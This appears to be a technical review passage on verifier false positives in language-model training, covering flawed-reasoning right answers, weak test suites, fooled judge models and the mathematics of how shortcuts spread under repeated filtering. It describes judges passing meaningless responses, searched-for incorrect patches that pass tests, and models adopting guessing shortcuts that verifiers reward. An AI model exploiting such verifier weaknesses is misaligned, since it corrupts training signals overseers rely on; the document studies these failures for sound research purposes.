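When a question has only a few possible answers, a model can guess the right one. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez et al., 2026) describes a physics question that asks, among other things, whether fitting a mute to a violin's bridge raises or lowers a resonance frequency. One model answered "down" because the amplitude of the resonance decreases. That answer is correct, but the frequency falls because the mute adds mass, not because the amplitude decreases.

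Errors can also cancel, as they did in one of the cookie solutions, or a question can be too coarse to expose them. Another question in the same study asked how many of a physical system's eigenvalues (numbers that characterise its possible states) lie below 14. A model's solution wrongly treated two eigenvalues as identical. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, so both lie below 14 and the count was still right. If the limit had been 11.8, no solution that treated them as equal could have counted correctly.

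An incomplete test suite passes programs that fail on untested inputs. Suppose the task is to find the largest number in a list, and every test uses positive numbers. A program that starts its running maximum at 0 passes every test but returns 0 for the list −3, −5.

If the reference answer is wrong, the verifier can accept a wrong output and reject sound ones. If the stored answer to the cookie problem were 4.5, the output whose only mistake was adding 4 and 2 would pass, and both sound solutions ending in 6 would fail.

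Judge models sometimes accept responses they should reject. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites judges that approved a response consisting of a single colon.

Lucky guesses and cancelling errors produce flawed positives, which comparing final answers more accurately cannot remove. The other three sources also let wrong answers through.

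### Right answers with flawed reasoning

Counting flawed positives requires reading solutions that reached the right answer. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had people with doctoral-level training in mathematics read such solutions from twelve open models in the Qwen and Llama families and look for the first wrong step in each.

| Problem set | Right-answer solutions | With a wrong step | Share |
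|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH (competition) | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad level) | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

These are shares of right-answer outputs, not values of α. They rose with difficulty for every model, and no model was much worse than the rest. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern when annotators read a random sample of right-answer solutions from one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct.

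A larger model does not necessarily reason more soundly. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, compared models on AIME problems, using a separate reward model to choose each model's best solution from 256. Among solutions with right answers, flawed reasoning was more common in those from Llama-3.1-70B than in those from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a mathematics model about a fiftieth of its size. The Llama model skipped more steps and made more logical errors. Drawing more samples raised accuracy, but inspection still found flawed reasoning in some solutions with right answers.

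More recent models still produce flawed positives. Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard questions. They left out multiple-choice questions to limit guessing. Physicists annotated 174 of the solutions, two language models debated all of them, and the lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. Of the 154 solutions with right answers, 24 (15.6%) contained a false step.

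Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, looked for shortcuts instead of false steps. They counted a solution as invalid if it replaced the essential step of a problem with a shortcut such as a guess, a remembered formula or a numerical search. A panel of three language models judged 3,528 solutions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The share of right answers that rested on shortcuts ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, included as a weak reference. Among all solutions, right or wrong, the panel flagged 2.2% on textbook problems, 28.3% on competition problems and 37.4% on HLE.

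Factors other than difficulty also affected how often the panel flagged solutions. It flagged 42% of solutions to HLE's mathematics questions but only 16% of those on PHYBench, which is among the hardest sets in the study. Ren and colleagues suggest that a whole number is easier to find by search than a symbolic formula, but they have not tested this explanation.

A benchmark's proportions do not always reflect how often models make errors. Zheng and colleagues fixed the numbers of right and wrong answers in *ProcessBench*, but the share of flawed solutions among the right ones could still vary. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a set of annotated solutions in science and logic, balanced sound and flawed reasoning by design, so its proportions do not show how often models reason badly.

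### Answer checkers, code tests and judges

Programs that compare final answers make mistakes mostly by rejecting correct ones. Gupta and Joshi report that in mathematics, at most 1% of the answers that rule-based checkers accept are wrong. But the checkers accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers on average, and only 35% to 58% on general science questions.

How often a checker errs depends heavily on its settings. In one audit, a researcher rewrote reference answers in mathematically equivalent forms and tested them on four configurations of widely used checkers. The strictest accepted 53.8% of the rewrites and the most lenient 95.2%. The audit also found a checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more, but such false acceptances are rare.

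These figures cover only the final answer. If a checker passes almost no wrong answers on MATH, but nearly a fifth of the solutions with right answers contain a wrong step, then almost all of its false positives are flawed positives.

Faulty reference answers cause both false negatives and false positives. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 HLE physics questions and judged the stored answer wrong or physically defective in 16. A verifier using such a reference rejects every right answer, but it accepts a wrong one only if the model makes the same mistake. Faulty references therefore probably cause more false negatives than false positives when the range of possible answers is wide.

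When code tests err, they tend to accept wrong programs. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that expanded HumanEval's tests 80-fold, which lowered measured pass rates by up to 28.9%. Extended test suites can also be wrong. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined all 2,821 programs in one group that had passed a weak suite and failed an extended one. The first version of its audit rules classed 68.8% of the programs as wrong, but after several revisions, signed by a human adjudicator, the figure fell to 47.6%. The other failures had different causes, such as extra tests that rejected correct code or used inputs the problem did not allow.

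Another study in the survey used an automated attacker to search for patches that were known to be incorrect but passed the tests for bug-fixing tasks in SWE-bench Verified. It found one for 18.4% of sampled tasks at the first attempt and 28.5% with repeated attempts. These figures measure how many test suites accept an incorrect patch that a determined search can find. Incorrect patches produced without such a search may pass less often. When language models wrote new tests to catch the incorrect patches, 61.9% of the tests were defective and rejected the reference patch, so code tests can also be too strict.

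A formal proof checker such as Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem. An audit of five Lean benchmarks listed 4,833 findings, including statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove.

Judge models usually accept more wrong answers than rule-based checkers do, but some are very strict. Gupta and Joshi report these error rates, where "right" and "wrong" again refer to the final answer:

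| Verifier | Outputs tested | Wrong outputs it passed | Right outputs it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | Answers to MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% |
| Language-model judge | Answers to MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | A set with artificially corrupted answers | 2.0% | 39.2% |

Judges also differ greatly in how easily a meaningless response can fool them. Single symbols and stock openings raised the average false positive rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B, compared with 14.6% for GPT-4o and 6.0% for o1. All four models date from 2024, so newer judges may be harder to fool this way.

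### Why false positives gather on hard prompts

A low false positive rate does not guarantee clean training data, because the result also depends on s, the share of the model's outputs that are valid. Take a verifier that passes 2% of invalid outputs and every valid one, so α = 0.02 and β = 0. For 10,000 outputs, the results are:

| Valid share of all outputs, s | Valid outputs that pass | Invalid outputs that pass | Valid share of passes |
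|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 100 | 98% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 180 | 85% |
| 5% | 500 | 190 | 72% |
| 2% | 200 | 196 | 51% |
| 1% | 100 | 198 | 34% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 200 | 5% |

The number of invalid outputs that pass only doubles from the top of the table to the bottom, while the number of valid ones that pass falls by a factor of 500. Once fewer than about one in fifty solutions are valid, which is roughly α, most passes are false positives. With the language-model judge that has the 33.6% error rate, this happens when valid solutions are still much more common. The share of its passes that are right falls from 71% when half of the outputs are right to under 3% when one in a hundred is.

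Now suppose that half the prompts in a training set have s = 50% and half have s = 1%, and the trainer samples each equally often. The hard prompts produce only 5.5% of the passes but 66% of the false positives. Dropping their passes would remove those false positives but also lose 2% of the valid solutions. Those few solutions are to problems the model hardly ever solves, and they may be the most useful ones in the set.

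A prompt that the model cannot solve will still supply training data if the trainer samples it often enough. If each wrong output passes with probability α = 0.02, the chance of at least one pass in 32 attempts, the number Singh and colleagues used for MATH, is 48%. A trainer who sees one pass in 32 cannot tell from the verdicts whether the model found a rare correct solution or the verifier accepted a wrong one.

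The same arithmetic could account for most of the rise that Zheng and colleagues measured. Suppose a model gets the right answer to 90% of GSM8K problems and 30% of Omni-MATH problems. If 3.5% and 51.8% of those right answers, respectively, have flawed reasoning, α is 24% on GSM8K and 18% on Omni-MATH. The flawed share of passes rises about fifteenfold, even though the verifier passes a slightly smaller share of flawed solutions on the harder set. The difference in solution length is far too small to explain the result, although longer solutions offer more chances for error. Solutions to the hardest problems averaged only about eight steps, compared with five for GSM8K.

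The error rates α and β vary from prompt to prompt. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* notes that real errors can depend on content, and in that case treats its constant rates as averages. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that, without reference answers, failed 49% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. In the table above, a β of 49% would reduce the valid share of passes from 34% to 20% at s = 1%.

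The same paper also reports that a judge of this kind caught 68% of wrong responses from weak models but only 17% from strong ones. A stronger model produces more valid solutions, which raises the share of accepted outputs that are valid, but its mistakes may be harder to detect.

### Disagreement among annotators

People who read the same solution often disagree about whether and where it goes wrong. Yeadon and colleagues gave 18 solutions to six annotators. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was right, 86% on whether the solution contained an error, and 43% on which step contained the first one. The 14% disagreement over whether there was an error is close to the share of right answers in their main study that had flawed reasoning, which was 15.6%. The lead author had to decide the label for 16 of the 24 flawed positives, so the 15.6% figure depends heavily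 on one person's judgement.

Zheng and colleagues required more agreement. They had three experts judge each solution and added up to two more until three gave the same verdict. They discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three experts agreed. Agreement is harder to reach on flawed solutions, because experts who find an error must also agree on the first wrong step, while those who find none need only say so. Five experts could all find an error and still fail to agree. The discarded solutions may therefore include a disproportionate number of flawed ones, in which case the published shares of flawed solutions are too low.

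Some solutions are too difficult for annotators to judge. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorted flawed positives into six kinds, including "miracle steps", where a solution jumps to a crucial result in a way the annotators cannot follow. Such a jump may be nonsense, or it may be a valid step the annotators do not know. The study dropped four problems that were too hard for its annotators or left them unsure how to interpret the solution. If audits tend to drop the hardest problems, they exclude the ones where flawed reasoning is probably most common.

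### Errors by model judges

Language models can read far more solutions than people can, but they miss many flawed positives. Zhang and colleagues tested eleven process reward models, which score each step of a solution, on the 521 flawed positives in *ProcessBench*. Pooled over the four problem sets, the best model located the error in 66% of cases, and eight of the eleven did so in fewer than a quarter. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) spent over 500 hours of human labour labelling frontier models' solutions to harder problems, drawn from recent open-ended mathematics. The model that led the earlier test scored 78.3 on *ProcessBench* but 37.3 on *Hard2Verify*.

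Telling a judge the right answer may not help it find faulty reasoning in solutions that reach that answer. Yeadon and colleagues had eight models look for errors with and without the right answer. Knowing the answer raised the detection rate by 30 percentage points on solutions with wrong answers. On flawed positives, detection went from 52% to 44%, a change within the margin of error. The judges were mostly comparing answers, which doesn't help with outputs that have already passed an answer check.

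A wrong reference answer can make judges miss errors they would otherwise catch. In a further test, seven of the judges read solutions with wrong answers and were told that those answers were known to be correct. The share of solutions they flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when they had the true answer. In 177 cases a judge had found the exact first error when given no answer, and in 98 of those the false statement led it to pass the solution. A second check by a judge that sees the stored answer may therefore do little to catch errors in that answer.

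Ren and colleagues measured their panel's errors against 300 solutions that experts had labelled without knowing the panel's verdicts. The panel caught 63 of the 103 solutions that the experts called invalid and wrongly flagged 32 of the 190 that the experts cleared. Since misses outnumbered false alarms, Ren and colleagues treat all their published rates as lower bounds.

That conclusion does not follow, for the same reason that a low α does not guarantee clean data. With these error rates, a panel flags too many solutions as invalid whenever fewer than 30% truly are. If the true share were 10%, it would flag about 21%, close to the figure Ren and colleagues give for right answers from GPT-5.5 and from Claude Opus 4.7. The panel flagged only 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, so its false alarm rate clearly varies, and the published rates cannot simply be corrected. They could be too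 high for some models and too low for others. Only one expert labelled each solution, so some of the panel's apparent errors may also be the expert's.

Another of their experiments suggests that the panel detects real shortcuts. They told three strong models not to use shortcuts and allowed them to decline a problem. Under the strictest version of this instruction, the share of right answers fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, while the share that were both right and free of shortcuts fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. Most of the lost right answers were therefore ones the panel would have rejected for using shortcuts. However, the same expert labels shaped both the instruction and the panel, so this is not independent confirmation.

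Newer judges can be very accurate when they flag an error. In *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026), a human inspector examined 180 responses that GPT-5.6 Sol had flagged and found a wrong step in every one. The inspector started from the step the model had identified, which makes agreement more likely than in a blind reading. Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine frontier judges are worth about two independent votes.

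### When a slip is harmless

The largest uncertainty is what should count as flawed. Yeadon and colleagues classified their 24 flawed positives by how the error related to the answer. Eight had an error in an approach that was later abandoned or a step that was later repaired. Seven contained a false claim about a side issue, and seven contained a numerical or algebraic error that did not affect the answer. The argument for the answer itself failed in only two, the violin and eigenvalue solutions. The share of right answers with flawed reasoning is therefore 15.6% if harmless errors count and 1.3% if they do not.

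Other audits define a flawed solution differently. Wang and colleagues let annotators ignore minor errors that did not affect the answer, but counted a solution as flawed if it skipped essential steps. Yeadon and colleagues counted every false statement but not a missing proof. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) gave its judge the strictest rule: any invalid, unsupported or skipped step makes a solution flawed. Rates from these audits are therefore not comparable, even for the same model and problems.

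Ren and colleagues' definition can even exclude a solution that proves its answer. In one of their examples, the task is to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model estimated their size from the sixth root, tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied sequences of primes until one gave the right product. Ren and colleagues call this a shortcut because it bypasses the number theory that the problem was meant to test. But a number has only one prime factorisation, so the final multiplication proves the answer, even though the solution is a poor demonstration of number theory.

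If a solution counts as valid when its reasoning supports its answer, most of the 24 physics solutions are valid and the lower figure is closer to the truth. The higher figure also matters for training, because fine-tuning reinforces false side remarks and miscalculations that happened not to affect the answer, and the same mistakes may change the answer to another problem. Errors that the model later corrects within a solution are harder to judge, because training on them teaches it both to make the mistake and to correct it.

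## When false positives grow, persist or die out: the mathematics

The error rates measured so far describe a model at one point in training. If 20% of the solutions that pass are flawed, that share could grow, stay the same or fall to zero over repeated rounds. The outcome depends mainly on whether the verifier repeats its errors and whether one flawed approach passes on many prompts. The figures in the worked examples below are invented, except where they come from a named experiment.

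Most of them assume exact refitting, which means unlimited samples and an M-step that reproduces the filtered distribution perfectly.

### Errors that change from round to round

Take a judge model that makes random mistakes. It passes each valid output with probability 1 − β and each invalid one with probability α, and its verdict on one output has no bearing on the next. Write L(y) for the verifier likelihood, p(pass|x, y). The first round multiplies the original model's probabilities p_0(y) by L(y), the second multiplies them by L(y) again, and after t rounds

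p_t(y) ∝ p_0(y) · L(y)^t.

Each round therefore multiplies the odds of valid to invalid outputs by (1 − β)/α. With α = β = 0.1, this factor is 9. A model that starts with 20% valid outputs (odds of 0.25) reaches 69% after one round (odds of 2.25) and 95% after two (odds of about 20).

The rise to 2.25 correctly applies Bayes' rule to one passed check. Odds of 20 would be right for an output that had passed two independent checks, but the second-round outputs are new samples that the judge has checked only once each. The loop counts the same verifier's evidence again in every round.

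This reuse helps when errors are random, because each round leaves fewer invalid outputs. It is less desirable when the pass probabilities express real uncertainty. Suppose a question has two defensible answers, the judge passes A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, and the model initially gives each equally often. The model gives A 60% of the time after one round, 88% after five and 98% after ten, although there is no new evidence about the question.

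EM is a method of maximum likelihood, and this is where maximum likelihood leads. The probability of the recorded pass, Σ_y p(y)L(y), is greatest when the model puts all its probability on the outputs with the highest L. One round from the original model gives a posterior over outputs, and further rounds move away from that posterior towards the maximum. The distribution after t rounds is also the optimum of

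E_q[log L(y)] − (1/t) KL(q‖p_0),

so the pull of the original model after ten rounds is a tenth of what it was after one. Restarting every M-step from the pretrained model, as STaR and ReST-EM do, doesn't restore this pull under exact refitting, because the training samples still come from the latest model.

Outputs with a higher L eventually dominate, even if the difference is tiny. If the judge passes valid solutions 90% of the time and anything with a certain stock opening 95% of the time, outputs with the stock opening would take about 85 rounds to grow from 1% of the total to half, far more than the handful of rounds that ReST-EM uses.

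### The threshold for random errors

The factor (1 − β)/α is above 1 exactly when 1 − α − β is above 0. Filtering with random errors therefore improves the odds whenever the verifier passes valid outputs more often than invalid ones. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived the same threshold for GRPO. They write J for 1 − α − β, a quantity that statisticians call Youden's index. For a single prompt with one good and one bad kind of output, they find that the share b of bad outputs changes as

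db/dt = −η · [J/σ(b)] · [b(1 − b)]²,

where η is the learning rate and σ(b) is the standard deviation of the noisy reward. Everything else on the right is positive, so the sign of J alone sets the direction. If J is positive, b falls to 0 however noisy the verifier is. Rad and colleagues summarise this as "rate, not fate", meaning that noise slows learning without changing where it ends.

They tested the idea by training Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 10,239 Python problems. They treated the full test suites as the ground truth, so "invalid" here means a program that fails the tests. They then flipped each verdict at random with chosen probabilities. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training. The table gives its accuracy after 1,410 updates, averaged over five runs, and the factor by which exact filtering would multiply the odds.

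| α | β | J | (1 − β)/α | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | no invalid output passes | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 4.5 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | no invalid output passes | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2% |

Accuracy rose clearly when J was positive, barely moved at zero and collapsed when J was negative. The runs were too short to show whether all the models with positive J would end up at the same accuracy, and Rad and colleagues leave that open. The collapse was surprisingly large for a J of only −0.1, and they suspect that the failing model wrote longer answers, which the training software cut off and marked as failures, lowering J further.

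In the two settings with J = 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues cite this in support of a result about late training, in which the share of bad outputs falls as 1/t² if β is zero and as 1/t if it is not. But that result predicts the opposite, since the setting with β = 0 should have converged faster and it did worse. A model at 15% accuracy is also far from late training. Their main equation fits better, because at the starting accuracy J/σ is about 1.56 when all the errors are false negatives and 0.68 when they are all false positives, so learning should begin more than twice as fast with only false negatives.

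With a KL penalty and a positive J, b settles between zero and the reference model's value, at a point that depends on J. Noise therefore affects the final accuracy as well as the speed of convergence.

The threshold isn't a reliable guide for every model, either. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments that flipped the rewards for whole questions at a time. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with 40% of the questions flipped, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J is still 0.4.

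### Errors that repeat exactly

For a deterministic check, L(y) is 0 or 1, so L(y)^t equals L(y) and all the filtering happens in the first round. The table compares the answer check on the three-class prompt (20% valid, 5% flawed, 75% wrong) with a judge that has the same error rates, α = 1/16 and β = 0, but errs at random.

| Valid share of outputs | Answer check | Judge with random errors |
|---|---|---|
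| Before training | 20% | 20% |
| After one round | 80% | 80% |
| After two rounds | 80% | 98.5% |
| After three rounds | 80% | 99.9% |

With the answer check, EM on this single prompt converges in one round, and the flawed share stays at 20% from then on. No one could have seen the difference from the error rates measured before training. After one round, the only invalid outputs left are those the answer check accepts, so α on the new model's outputs is 1 and J has dropped from 0.94 to 0.

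Rad and colleagues let error rates drift during training and say that their equation then gives the direction of learning at each moment. A positive J at the start does not determine the outcome if training drives J to zero. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* makes a related criticism of research on noisy verifiers, which mostly treats errors as random corruption, whereas a weak test suite's errors persist on particular tasks.

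Exact refitting preserves the four-to-one ratio of valid to flawed solutions, but gradient training can change it. In a model with a separate adjustable score, or logit, for each way of answering a prompt, a GRPO step raises the logit of each passing way in proportion to its current probability. The most common passing way therefore gains most, and Rad and colleagues show that it eventually ends up with all the probability.

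This can favour the flawed solution even when valid ones are four times as common in total. Suppose the valid 20% consists of five methods at 4% each, the flawed 5% is a single method, and the wrong outputs are spread thinly over many kinds. If the answer check decides which methods count as good, their equations give the following course of training.

| Stage | Valid | Flawed | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
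| Start | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| Valid share at its peak | 37% | 22% | 41% |
| Valid and flawed equal | 34% | 34% | 32% |
| Later | 17% | 69% | 14% |
| Later still | 5% | 92% | 4% |

The pass rate rises throughout. In a real network, the five valid methods would share many steps and so reinforce one another, which this model leaves out. Fine-tuning on filtered samples has the same bias at its first gradient step, but training to convergence removes it, because the network then matches the filtered distribution regardless of the optimisation path. An M-step that stops early removes only part of the bias.

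### Chance and small samples

With a finite number of samples, the flawed share changes randomly from round to round. Suppose the trainer keeps ten passing outputs for one prompt and the M-step fits those ten exactly. If a fifth of the model's passing outputs are flawed, the ten will contain two flawed outputs on average, but could easily contain one or three. The standard deviation of the flawed share after one round is about 13 percentage points. Each round starts from the share the previous round produced, so these errors accumulate.

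Eventually a round will, by chance, contain only valid or only flawed solutions, and with exact fitting the other kind never comes back. The probability that flawed solutions take over equals their initial share, because the expected share after each round is the same as the share before it. For example, if the initial share is 0.2, the average final share is also 0.2, and since the process always ends at 0 or 1, it must end at 1 a fifth of the time. With ten kept outputs, reaching 0 or 1 takes roughly ten rounds on average.

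Population geneticists use the same mathematics, the Wright–Fisher model, for genes that confer no advantage. Rad and colleagues describe the effect of finite sampling in GRPO as genetic drift. The random part of each GRPO update shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples per prompt.

On the hard prompt from the M-step examples (1% valid, 4% flawed), one round of 32 attempts can be enough to lose one kind:

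| Passing outputs among 32 attempts | Probability |
|---|---|
| Flawed only | 53% |
| Both kinds | 20% |
| None | 19% |
| Valid only | 8% |

Drift doesn't change the average share of flawed solutions across many prompts, but it removes the variety within each prompt. If a thousand prompts each start with a fifth of their passing outputs flawed, about 200 end up with only flawed solutions and about 800 with only valid ones. If the trainer later switches to a verifier that can recognise the flaw, there may be no valid solutions left to select for those 200 prompts.

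A real network fits all prompts together, so a habit that appears across the whole training set drifts much less than it would if each prompt were fitted separately. Over 50,000 solutions, roughly the most that ReST-EM could keep from MATH in one round, sampling error would typically move the share of a habit found in 20% of solutions by only 0.2 percentage points. Widespread habits therefore grow or shrink almost entirely because of how often solutions that use them pass, rather than by chance.

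### A shortcut that works on many prompts

One simple case is a model that answers every prompt either by taking a shortcut, which passes at rate g, or by attempting sound reasoning, which passes at rate m. The rate m may be low because the model often makes mistakes in its reasoning. If training can change only how often the model chooses each approach, every round multiplies the odds of the shortcut by g/m.

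Suppose the shortcut is guessing among four options, so that g = 0.25, and the model starts by guessing half the time. After three rounds, the share of guessing falls to 7% on prompts where sound reasoning passes 60% of the time, but rises to 94% on prompts where it passes 10% of the time.

On the hard prompts, the valid share of outputs falls from 5% to 0.6% after three rounds, while the pass rate rises from 17.5% to 24%. These prompts would look safe by the earlier threshold, because at the start all valid outputs pass and only 13% of invalid ones do, so J is 0.87. But the threshold compares finished solutions, whereas this model controls only whether it attempts a valid solution, and most of its attempts fail.

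When half the prompts are of each kind and the model chooses its approach without regard to the prompt, the outcome depends on how the trainer counts passes. If every pass counts equally, sound reasoning passes 35% of the time on average against 25% for guessing. The odds of guessing fall by a factor of 0.71 each round and tend to zero. Per-prompt normalisation, which the M-step needs in order to climb the mean of log P, gives a different result. If w is the share of guessing, one round changes it to

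w′ = ½ · [0.25w / (0.25w + 0.6(1 − w)) + 0.25w / (0.25w + 0.1(1 − w))].

| Share of guessing | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompts only | 50% | 29% | 15% | 7% | 0 |
| Hard prompts only | 50% | 71% | 86% | 94% | 100% |
| Both, every pass counts | 50% | 42% | 34% | 27% | 0 |
| Both, per-prompt normalisation | 50% | 50% | 51% | 51% | 52% |

The 52% is stable because guessing grows below that level and shrinks above it, so even a model that starts with hardly any guessing ends up there. At that point the mean pass rate is 30%, compared with 35% for a model that never guesses. But the mean of log P is higher, because guessing raises the pass rate on the hard prompts from 10% to 18%, which increases the mean of log P by more than the loss on the easy prompts reduces it.

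Different pass rates can reverse the effect of normalisation. Suppose guessing passes 50% of the time on yes/no questions and 1% on numerical ones, while reasoning passes 30% and 10% of the time. Guessing then takes over if every pass counts equally, but dies out under normalisation.

A larger network may be able to distinguish the two kinds of prompt. Each kind then follows its own row in the table, and the model guesses only on prompts where it reasons poorly. This policy is the best under either objective, but the model keeps using the shortcut on the problems where its reasoning most needs to improve.

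The rates g and m can also change during training. If m starts at 0.1 and is multiplied by 1.5 each round, the share of guesses rises from 50% to 82% after three rounds, then falls to 36% by the sixth. Someone who stopped the run after three rounds would expect guessing to remain dominant. But sound reasoning might not improve that quickly when most of the training data consists of guesses.

The rarer a shortcut is at the start, the longer it takes to spread. With g/m at 2.5, a shortcut needs about five rounds to go from 1% to half of all outputs, and about ten to get there from 0.01%. A rare enough shortcut may never start spreading. One that appears in a millionth of outputs and passes a quarter of the time would yield no passes in most rounds, even with the 240,000 samples that ReST-EM draws for MATH.

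Experiments on reinforcement learning with deliberately faulty verifiers point to similar factors. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) concludes that the damage from rewarding a particular behaviour depends mainly on how often the model shows that behaviour at the start and how well the behaviour agrees with the true reward. In another test, the verifier accepted numerical answers within some distance of the right one. Accepting errors on only one side did more damage than accepting them on both, even though it halved the range of accepted wrong answers. With a one-sided range, the verifier rewards the same habit of overestimating (or underestimating) on every problem.

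These calculations do not explain how real models discover shortcuts. Gupta and Joshi consider the lack of a theory that does so the largest gap in the field, at least for GRPO and similar methods, because existing analysis covers only random errors.

### Spurious programs

False positives were a problem before chain-of-thought training. Guu, Pasupat and colleagues (2017), in *From Language to Programs*, trained a neural network to turn instructions into short programs that move objects around a simulated scene. The training data gave the correct final scene but not the program, so any program that produced that scene passed. One instruction is for the man in the yellow hat to move to the left of the woman in blue. A program that moves whoever has a red shirt to position 1 produces the same scene, but training on it would teach the model that "yellow hat" means "red shirt".

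Guu and colleagues use "spurious" for programs that pass but do not follow the instructions. They found an average of at least 1,600 passing programs per example, almost all of them spurious.

They describe two ways in which spurious programs persist. First, a model searches mostly among programs to which it already assigns high probability, so if the correct one starts with a low probability, the search misses it and training never raises that probability. Short programs have an advantage because they require fewer choices. In one of their illustrations, a model that chooses at random writes a short spurious program a hundred times as often as the longer correct one. Second, even if the search finds every passing program, the update weights them by their current probability, so in this example about 99% of the weight goes to the spurious program.

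Their remedy for the search was to add randomness. They used beam search, which extends a fixed number of the most probable partial programs at each step, and sometimes replaced a probable continuation with a random one. For the update, they flattened the weights. Writing λ for the exponent that they call β, the new weights are

q_λ(y) ∝ q*(y)^λ.

Setting λ to 1 gives the ordinary EM weights, and setting it to 0 gives every passing program the same weight. If the spurious program has a hundred times the weight of the correct one, λ = 0.25 reduces the ratio to about three. Removing duplicate solutions before fine-tuning has a similar effect for language models, but it only affects solutions the model has already sampled.

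Flattening alone can't identify the correct program. If one program in 1,600 is correct, equal weights give it 1/1,600 of that example's influence. Agreement between examples helps, because the correct reading of "yellow hat" passes whenever the phrase appears, while each spurious reading passes in a few scenes and fails in the others. Guu and colleagues suggest that the correct updates add up across examples and the spurious ones may cancel. In the terms used above, a misreading that seldom works elsewhere has a low g and dies out once the search has found the correct reading often enough for it to compete.

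A spurious method that works in many scenes does not cancel in this way. With ordinary weights and ordinary beam search, their model learned to refer to people only by position, such as "the second person", rather than by their hats or shirts. On one training example, it gave a single spurious program 89% of the probability. With random search and equal weights, no program for that example got more than about 12%, and several of the most probable ones were correct.

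The effect on test accuracy was mixed. These are medians of five runs with random search, on sequences of five instructions in three kinds of scene:

| Weights | Alchemy (mixing chemicals) | Tangrams (arranging shapes) | Scene (moving people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 48.3% | 34.3% | 33.5% |
| λ = 0.25 | 48.9% | 29.0% | 29.7% |
| λ = 0 | 46.3% | 23.5% | 42.4% |

Equal weights helped most when programs had to identify people, which they can do in several ways, and hurt when programs had to identify shapes, which they can do only by position. Guu and colleagues reason that flattening the weights helps early in training, when the model's probabilities are unreliable, and hurts once they become reliable. They suggest raising λ towards 1 as training proceeds.

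### A proof that wrong steps disappear

Chang, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *RL-STaR*, give conditions under which repeated filtering on final answers removes every wrong reasoning step. They study a simplified STaR without rationalisation. Each solution has N steps, and each step has M possible results, of which one is right. The model gets a step right with probability (1 + (M − 1)δ)/M, so δ is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect reasoning. The theorem assumes that:

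- each step depends only on the result of the step before it, so the model cannot look back at the question;
- N and M are fixed, and errors at a step fall evenly on all the wrong results;
- the training set covers every starting point once, with correct answers, and the trainer samples all of them equally often;
- samples are plentiful and the M-step reproduces their frequencies exactly;
- δ is above zero at every step, or at every step but one.

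Under these conditions δ tends to 1 at every step, and solutions that pass despite wrong steps disappear from the training data. The reason is easiest to see by comparing pass rates. Let D be the product of δ over all the steps except one. A solution that gets the remaining step right passes with probability (1 + (M − 1)D)/M, and one that gets it wrong passes with probability (1 − D)/M. Each round therefore multiplies the odds of the right result against any particular wrong one by

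[1 + (M − 1)D] / (1 − D).

This is the ratio m/g again, applied to a single step. It is above 1 whenever D is positive, which is why the theorem assumes the model does better than guessing. If two steps are pure guesswork, D is zero for every step, so right and wrong results pass equally often and training does not improve the model.

Suppose a model solves a problem in two steps, each with two possible results, and gets each step right 60% of the time. Both steps are right in 36% of attempts and both are wrong in 16%. Two wrong steps always cancel in this example, so those attempts also pass, and 31% of the passing solutions are flawed in the first round. That share falls to 17%, 4% and 0.2% in the next three rounds.

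The odds change much more slowly at the start when solutions are longer. With ten steps that are each right 60% of the time, D is 0.2⁹, and one round changes the odds by about one part in a million. If each of the ten steps is right 95% of the time, one round more than doubles the odds.

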